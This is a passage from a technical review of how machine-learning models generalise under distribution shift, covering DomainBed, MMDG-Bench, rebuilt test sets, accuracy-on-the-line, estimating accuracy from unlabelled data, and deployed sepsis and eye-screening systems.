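| Each training environment, held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Cases from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

MMD is another method that aligns features. Under every rule, the best method was less than one point ahead of ERM. ERM also beat the best published averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the data sets. They attribute this result to a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning. They don't regard the earlier work as refuted, because some of the specialised losses might improve with the same treatment.

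### How the validation data can decide the result

The averages hide a large reversal on Coloured MNIST, the digits whose colour is a spurious feature. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used cases from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. (These figures average over all the environments, including those where colour is a helpful clue.)

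Validation scores from the original training environments are a poor basis for choosing a model, because a network that relies on colour scores highest in both. Holding out one of the two environments doesn't work either, because each trial run then trains on only one and IRM's penalty requires at least two. On the other six data sets, IRM's average was almost two points below ERM's, even when cases from the test environment were used to choose the model.

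Group labels have a similar effect. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their selection using average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, and ERM's fell by 15.6 points to 57.9%. Group DRO still did better than ERM under the same selection rule, but ERM selected with group labels reached 73.5%, well ahead of Group DRO selected without them. In this comparison, selecting with group labels improved worst-group accuracy about twice as much as replacing ERM with Group DRO.

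Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing the settings with labelled cases from the test environment requires the developer to have them, and a developer who has them can also train on them. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same point about group labels, which most earlier methods used only for tuning.

Information about the test environment can also enter through pretraining. Most DomainBed networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this mattered on Office-Home, a set of pictures in four styles, including photographs. Training only the last layer gave an accuracy of 67.9%, slightly better than the 65.5% from training the whole network, so much of the accuracy must have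 come from ImageNet. When they started from a network pretrained on unlabelled images, training the whole network gave 57.3% and training only the last layer gave 43.4%. They recommend this kind of pretraining, or none, for comparing methods, though a developer who only wants an accurate system has no reason to give up the better starting point.

They also recommend testing each model in several environments at once. In one set of tests, choosing settings by accuracy in a single test environment raised average accuracy by 0.49 points over choosing them by accuracy in the training environments. When the same settings had to be used in three test environments, the gain fell to 0.10 points. Many claimed improvements over ERM are no larger than the gain from choosing settings by test accuracy.

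### MMDG-Bench in 2026

DomainBed predates many current methods, and it covers only images. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for systems that combine several signals, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers ERM and eight specialised methods on six data sets and 95 tasks, each with its own combination of training and test environments. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks. They tried each method's default settings and ten random alternatives, chose between them using held-out cases from the training environments, and trained with the chosen settings on two further random seeds.

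The specialised methods often change more than the loss. MOOSA, for example, adds training tasks such as predicting one signal's features from another's. JAT uses domain-adversarial training, and MBCD trains a network partly to imitate a running average of its earlier versions.

The table shows results after training on more than one environment. The column for all eight methods gives the unweighted average of their scores. The last column gives results for a network trained on data from the test environment, which indicates what is achievable.

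| Task | ERM | Average of the eight specialised methods | Best specialised method | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.6% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 73.2% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
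| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 64.3% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for the sentiment results, where the average specialised method did worse than ERM. But "marginal" understates the gains for the motors, where the best method gained 8.3 points, and for the kitchens, where the best method closed 45% of the gap between ERM and the network trained on target data.

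The best score in each row also overstates the gain a developer could expect, because the best method is known only after testing. MBCD came first on the kitchens and last on the motors, where it scored 0.8 points below ERM. However, three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of task and signals that Dong and colleagues tested with several training environments. The ten share data sets, so they are not independent, but a developer who had chosen MOOSA in advance would have gained some average accuracy in every one.

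The remaining shortfall is large. In one of the motors' four operating conditions, networks trained on the other three identified 42% of faults correctly with ERM and 51% with the best specialised method, while a network trained on data from that condition identified nearly all of them. The signals therefore contain enough information for the task, but the networks didn't learn to use it from the other conditions.

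More varied training data helped about as much as the better methods. Trained on video and sound from a single kitchen, ERM scored 51.3% on average in the other kitchens, and the best specialised method scored 57.0%. Adding a second training kitchen raised ERM to 59.8%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of having more data.

A model with much broader pretraining can do better still when the shift is in visual style. CLIP, which learned from pictures and text on the web, had no training on the task but recognised 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures. On the kitchens, however, the largest CLIP model scored only 33.0%, and the best general-purpose model that Dong and colleagues tried scored 39.7%, well below ERM.

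### When some target inputs are available

Some of the largest gains reported in 2026 come from methods that use unlabelled inputs from the target environment. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) combine such inputs with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. In their experiments, they fit a classifier to each of ten random subsets of the labelled source data and use mixtures of the classifiers' predictions as provisional labels for the target inputs. They then train a model to minimise the loss under the worst permitted mixture and the worst small shift in each input's features.

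In one experiment, the source data were photographs of house numbers and the target data were handwritten digits, with ten unlabelled examples of each digit. A network trained only on the house numbers with ordinary training (ERM) recognised 59.6% of the handwritten digits. STAR, an existing adaptation method, scored 66.8%, and adding the robust loss to it raised this to 91.3%. Kim and colleagues had tuned the methods with ten labelled target examples per class. When they tuned theirs without target labels, it scored 85.1%, still much higher than STAR alone.

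The Waterbirds results look just as good but are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues used the three larger groups as the source and the smallest group as the target, with 56 unlabelled target images. Their method scored 87.3% on the target, or 83.3% when tuned without target labels. ERM scored 48.4%, and Group DRO scored 61.4% when trained only on the source groups. But each group combines one type of bird with one background, so every target image shows a waterbird, and a classifier that labelled every image a waterbird would score 100%. The target score is therefore not comparable with worst-group accuracy, which would be 0% for that classifier because it would get every landbird wrong.

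On Coloured MNIST, the method scored only 7.5% on the smallest group, compared with 0.9% for ERM and 73.1% for group DRO with labelled target data. The method probably helped little because all ten source classifiers had learned to rely on colour, so no mixture of their predictions gave useful labels.

### Changing the data

If a network relies on misleading backgrounds, the developer can also train it on pictures of the same bird in front of many backgrounds. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), Yadav, Sharma and Yadav cut the main object out of each training photograph and used an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. They first trained the network to produce similar features for pictures of the same object with different backgrounds, then used Group DRO to train it to classify.

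The new method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 92.3% for last-layer retraining and 91.6% for ordinary Group DRO. The 0.2-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs, and Kirichenko and colleagues had themselves reported 92.9% for last-layer retraining. The gain was clearer on MetaShift, another collection of photographs in which the context changes. The new method scored 81.7% on it, compared with 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 67.1% for Group DRO. The best earlier method that creates new training images scored 78.3%.

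This experiment changed both the data and the objective. When Yadav and colleagues left out the step that makes features similar and trained on the generated images with Group DRO alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, below the 91.6% for Group DRO without any generated images. So the generated images helped only when the objective also made the features of linked images similar. The method also needs group labels and someone who knows that the background is the problem.

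Developers who can collect more real examples usually aim for equal numbers from every group, but this may be expensive when one group is rare. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether this balance is necessary. They used a model whose features follow bell-shaped distributions to calculate how accuracy on a balanced test set depends on the training mix. In one case with four groups, a balanced training set gave an accuracy of 92.1%, but a tenth of the 117,649 mixes they considered gave at least 91.8%. They also tested real networks on 343 mixes of each of four data sets, and many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one.

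The calculation also shows which change of mix improves accuracy fastest, which is sometimes not a move towards equal shares. Pan and colleagues tested this on 9,000 images made in the same way as Waterbirds. Repeating examples from the smaller groups until all groups were equal left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.6% against 37.6%. Repeating examples to match the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%. (Their figures for discarding examples contain an error, since the average over groups is lower than the worst group's accuracy.) They chose the starting mix because the theory predicted a large advantage there, so 17 points is not a typical gain. For many other starting mixes, the two directions are largely the same.

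### From benchmarks to deployment

Researchers designed many of these shifts themselves. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons. WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, uses data sets from real applications, with shifts to new environments and in the mix of groups. For one of these data sets, CivilComments, the WILDS score is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, each of which combines a label with an identity that the comment mentions. Kirichenko and colleagues report 55.6% for ERM, 69.9% for Group DRO and 70.1% for last-layer retraining. So known groups also help outside artificial pictures, but someone still has to choose the identities and label the comments.

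Most of these benchmarks also don't test how models handle change over time, but Wild-Time splits its data by date and tests models on cases from after the training period. This is closer to deployment than a random split, which puts cases from the same month in both the training and test sets. Even so, a split by date covers only past changes, and future changes may be different.

A ranking can also change when the test includes ordinary equipment problems. When Dong and colleagues tested their trained networks on blurred video, accuracy on the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures fell by 8 to 13 points, and SimMMDG, which had been second on clean video and sound, dropped to seventh. Removing the video lowered every method's accuracy by at least 36 points. A more accurate method can also have less reliable confidence scores. CMRF was more accurate than ERM on this task, but its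 confidence scores were the worst of the nine methods at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Worst-group accuracy does not account for how often each group occurs in use. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison on Waterbirds, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (91.4% against 63.7%) but lower average accuracy (93.5% against 97.0%). If waterbirds on land, about 1% of the training images, are the worst group for both models, and the mix of the other groups stays the same, Group DRO makes fewer errors overall only when waterbirds on land exceed about 12% of cases. A hospital or a bank can estimate such a share from its own records, but not from a benchmark.

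## Comparisons of many trained models: what predicts accuracy on new data

Researchers can collect hundreds of trained models and run them all on new data to see which stay accurate, rather than training a few networks under controlled conditions. These studies can measure how much years of tuning against the same test images have inflated published scores, which theory could not settle.

### Rebuilt test sets

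Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each. They wanted fresh images from the same distribution, so they repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students labelled the images, following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years and paid crowd workers to check them. The new CIFAR-10 set contains 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet set contains 10,000.

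Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG (a standard network) | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

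Sampling error is too small to explain these drops. Either the old scores were inflated by tuning (the adaptivity gap), or the new images differ from the old ones in spite of all the care. A single model's results fit both explanations. Many models together can separate them, because later models are the product of more tuning on the old test images. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost the most, and in fact they lost the least. In percentages, the new accuracies follow

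$$\text{CIFAR-10: }\ 1.69\cdot\text{old}-72.7\qquad\qquad\text{ImageNet: }\ 1.11\cdot\text{old}-20.2$$

so a rise from 90% to 95% on the old CIFAR-10 test set goes with a rise from about 79% to 88% on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. An inflation of equal size in every model would leave the ranking intact too, but it would have to extend to the older methods, which Recht and colleagues implemented themselves.

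The remaining explanation is the images themselves. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidate images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) also attributes much of the drop on new test sets to a larger share of confusing images. ImageNet models therefore lost about 11 points of accuracy because of a shift that the new test set's makers had tried hard to avoid.

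Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated the exercise for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy reuse. One reason may be that competing models make similar predictions. In the earlier example, the best of twenty independent guessers gained nine points by luck. If all twenty had given nearly the same answers, picking the highest score would have gained almost nothing. But scores fell sharply for a broad range of models when Miller took the questions from other kinds of text.

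### Accuracy on the line

Rebuilt test sets shift the data only mildly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked whether the same regularity holds under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and on cases from a different source (out-of-distribution).

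They plotted the two against each other after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. On many data sets the models then lie close to a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

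| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
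| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In tests on CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, regularisation, training length or number of training examples moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on new data. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy on new data by about as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy would predict.

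A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the inputs in the two classes follow bell curves centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The probit accuracy of a linear classifier $\theta$ is then $\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)$. Suppose that in the new data $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. The probit accuracy becomes

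$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the second term nearly vanishes. Every classifier's probit accuracy is then multiplied by the same factor, $\alpha/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

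The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If the new data reverse a spurious feature's correlation with the label, $\Delta$ points against every model that relies on that feature, and the second term can be large. The linear trend can also fail if the data's covariance changes shape. Adding random noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images reduced $R^2$ to 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

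### Effective robustness

If better ordinary accuracy brings better accuracy elsewhere, a method that claims to make models robust should deliver something on top of that. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above the line, meaning its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Here are two imaginary networks, with predictions from the CIFAR-10 formula above:

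| Network | Old test set | Line predicts | New test set | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.5% | 88% | +3.5 points |
| B | 97% | 91.2% | 91% | −0.2 points |

For a developer choosing between the two for use on such images, B is the better choice because it is right more often. But A's training method has produced a gain that does not come from raising ordinary accuracy, which is all that B's method has done.

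Few training methods have had an effect like A's. In 2020, Rohan Taori and others compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and adversarial changes, rarely carried over to natural differences between data sets. Most methods gave no effective robustness to those natural differences. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap. Miller likewise reports that the linear trend held in most cases for methods designed to improve robustness, and conjectures that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove the drop in accuracy.

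Extra training data did not always move networks off the line either. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had first been trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate in both distributions but stayed on the line. On the wildlife camera images, they followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet prepares a network for a camera in a new position because its photographs show animals and objects from many angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

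Networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 did deviate from its line. ImageNet networks can classify CIFAR-10 images directly because ImageNet includes the same classes. They lost less accuracy on the rebuilt images than the line predicts. They still lost some, so those images are probably harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets. Two versions of CLIP were slightly above the line. Training on the task tends to reduce this advantage. Miller and colleagues describe a parallel study in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness.

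CLIP's robustness on variants of ImageNet was much more striking, and its loss was one possible cause. CLIP trains on a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of an image towards those of its caption and away from those of other captions. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tested this explanation against four others: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of text in training and the use of text prompts in testing. They found that variety was the main cause and that the other factors, including the loss, contributed little or nothing.

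### Equal scores, different results

The clearest exception to the linear trend in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models must detect breast cancer that has spread. The new data come from a hospital that is not in the training set and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

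Several features predict the label well at the original hospitals, and neither the training loss nor the validation score determines which a network will use. This problem is called underspecification. The difference appears only in a stress test, such as one on slides from another laboratory. Random starting values account for some of the spread in accuracy, but it remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the score at the original hospitals a better predictor. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

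Validating more carefully at the same hospitals therefore won't help a developer find the good models among many that score 95%. Using worst-group accuracy as the validation score may not help either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested models on data whose mix of sources had changed. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the change was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy after it. The size of the change was a much better predictor, but developers seldom know it in advance.

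### When better scores go with worse results

Models with higher validation accuracy can also be less accurate on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher accuracy at the original hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they trained 24 copies of the last layer together, adding a loss that pushed the copies to rely on different features. Some of these copies were less accurate than ordinarily trained models at the original hospitals but more accurate at the new one.

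Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary networks trained for ten passes and plotted all ten seeds together, it disappeared, and they saw only models with equal validation scores but different results after the shift. They found inverse patterns in four of five further data sets. One involved sorting research abstracts into 172 subjects, with training and test abstracts from different years. On data like these, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary validation score will systematically pass over the models that do best after the shift.

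In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify memorised labelling mistakes, combined with many nuisance features (those irrelevant to the task), as one cause of the reversal. A model can't fit a mislabelled example using the relevant features, because they indicate the correct label, so it has to put small weights on whatever else distinguishes that example.

These weights do little harm until the distribution shifts. Suppose the relevant features give a positive case a score of 1, and anything above 0 counts as positive. The model also puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 nuisance features, which vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Together they change the score by about 0.2 either way, so the model almost never misses a positive case. If each nuisance feature then shifts by one unit in the direction that lowers the score, the typical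 score falls by 2 to −1, and the model misses nearly every positive case. With ten such features, the score would fall only to 0.8. Sanyal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of error rises with the number of nuisance features the model uses. In their simulations, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift, because a larger training set with the same rate of labelling mistakes contains more mistakes to memorise.

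Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. With correct labels, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rose together. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one-half and the networks fitted all the labels, the correlation was negative. It was positive, though weaker, among networks that stopped early, had stronger regularisation or were too small to fit every label. Most developers would tolerate far less corruption, so the experiment shows that fitting corrupted labels can reverse the correlation, but not how often this happens in practice. Avoiding such fitting takes little extra work and needs no new loss for the shift.

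### What a benchmark on the line can test

Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models with better ordinary accuracy nearly always have better accuracy elsewhere. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern does not show that spurious features are a minor problem in practice. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the pattern therefore contains no shift of this harmful kind. They find that most of the leading data sets show it, including many from DomainBed and WILDS.

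Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network trained to recognise a collapsed lung from X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network used the tube as a clue. If treated patients are as common at the test hospital as in the training data, the clue works there too, and a network that ignores it will score worse. Only a test with untreated patients would favour a network that relies on the lung itself.

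Harmful shifts may also be present in a benchmark but hidden by the average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches the new data for a subset on which models with better ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. They applied it to 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays from four sources and tested on a fifth. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the fifth source was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

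A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so they confirmed the result on models not used in the search. Random subsets showed strong positive correlations, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the method probably had not just selected hard or mislabelled images. But a negative correlation does not show how much accuracy is lost. If a better model loses one point on 77% of the images and gains ten on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. The result also varies between data sets. For PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the correlation was only −0.33 even on a subset of 8%.

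This limits how widely the negative findings about robust losses apply. In DomainBed, ERM matched methods designed to discard unstable features. If most features that help in training also help in the test environment, such methods can improve accuracy only slightly, and they can reduce it by discarding useful features. The DomainBed averages are therefore good evidence that a developer who expects this kind of shift can keep the ordinary loss, but weak evidence about shifts that reverse the relationship between a feature and the label.

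But they do not become evidence in favour of the losses. Researchers have tested the losses on shifts that were built to be harmful. On Coloured MNIST, IRM's advantage depended on using test cases to choose the model, and on Waterbirds, training on a balanced subsample slightly outperformed Group DRO. A misspecified benchmark can't explain these results. Considering only benchmarks off the line would also introduce a bias towards data on which ordinary training does badly. The choice of benchmark can't settle how often real deployments resemble such data.

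### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer needs labelled cases from a new environment to check whether it is on the line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a substitute that uses only unlabelled cases. The method is to count how often two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. Whenever accuracy on the new data falls on a line when plotted against accuracy on the old data, agreement across many pairs of networks does too, and the two lines nearly coincide.

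The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old data and on the new.
2. Apply the probit transformation and fit a line to the agreements.
3. Use that line to convert each network's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new.

For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the old images has a probit accuracy of 1.645, so the line predicts a probit accuracy of 1.205 on the new ones, or 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. The more elaborate version in the table below also uses each network's own agreements on the new data. ATC, the rival method, estimates accuracy from the network's confidence. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

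| New data | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The errors are largest on Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. The developer can tell that the estimates there may be unreliable, because the scatter in the agreements is visible without labels. The method needs several networks, but these can be saved versions from a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 on the ImageNet one. It doesn't work for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement lines differ from their accuracy lines.

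Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide. An older argument for using agreement assumes that the networks' confidence is well calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that this assumption failed on two shifted data sets, yet agreement still ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98.

Agreement between networks can't reveal a mistake that they all share. If every network classifies Coloured MNIST by colour alone, they agree on every image in every environment, even as their accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. *ALSA* (2025) acknowledges that no method of this kind can be right under all conditions, and reports that earlier methods were off by more than 10 points on at least one data set.

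According to Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, error estimates from unlabelled data are often too optimistic, especially when the shift is large, so a cautious developer may prefer an upper limit on the error to a best guess. The approach they build on trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new. If the deployed model has a 5% error rate on the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 30% of new ones, the limit is $5+(30-2)=33\%$, plus an allowance for sampling error. Where old and new cases look alike, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the deployed model on similar inputs, which makes the limit needlessly high, so Mishra and Liu stop rewarding disagreement there. The limit holds only if the deployed model's error rate rises no more between the old data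 and the new than its rate of disagreement with the critic does, and checking that would take labels from the new environment.

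## Observation of predictive systems in use

Labels from a new environment eventually become available, as when doctors learn whether a patient developed sepsis or a biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer. Researchers can then measure the deployment gap directly, but to separate its causes they need to understand the setting where the system is used, such as a clinic or a road, as well as the error rate. None of the studies described here compared two loss functions in use, so we can only infer whether a different one would have helped.

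### A sepsis alarm and its successor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

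*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but the study found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, so for every 1,000 hospitalisations the model caught about 23 cases, missed 47 and raised about 170 false alarms.

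Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and don't capture what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 once the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients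 with several conditions.

The first version was trained on the wrong target, used an input that depended on doctors' habits, and was applied to patients who differed from one hospital to the next. A different loss would probably not have fixed it, because any loss computed from billing codes rewards predicting billing codes. A threshold based on the harm of each kind of error could have traded missed cases against false alarms, but it would have left the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

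Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used an ensemble of decision trees instead of logistic regression, and it defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition that looks for signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Each hospital could also refit the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems where the new version triggered the alerts and the old one ran silently. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. The table shows the new version's results with its threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each site.

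| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even after local refitting, the threshold that catches 60% of cases at one site would catch a different share at another. The 60% also overstates the share of all sepsis cases the model catches. The new version can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42%. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

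Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at a Boston health system without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition it was fitted to, 0.94 under the definition US regulators use to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 under the one they use for public-health surveillance. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Much of the 0.89 therefore seems to come from separating patients who were well enough to go home from those who weren't, which doctors can already do. The AUC was also 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Keeping only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference.

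The second version is clearly better, but Epic changed the target, the type of model and the training data at the same time, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still had the old one.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had a sound training target from the start. In laboratory tests it graded photographs of the retina about as well as eye specialists. In 2020 Emma Beede and others at Google described what happened when nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly for the photographs. Patients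 whose images were rejected had to be sent to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong, and slow internet connections made patients wait longer.

The gap in this case came from changed inputs and workflow. A loss that penalized each refusal, or training on dim photographs, might have made the system grade more of the dim photographs, though either could have added errors. Neither would have sped up the internet or shortened a patient's journey to the hospital.

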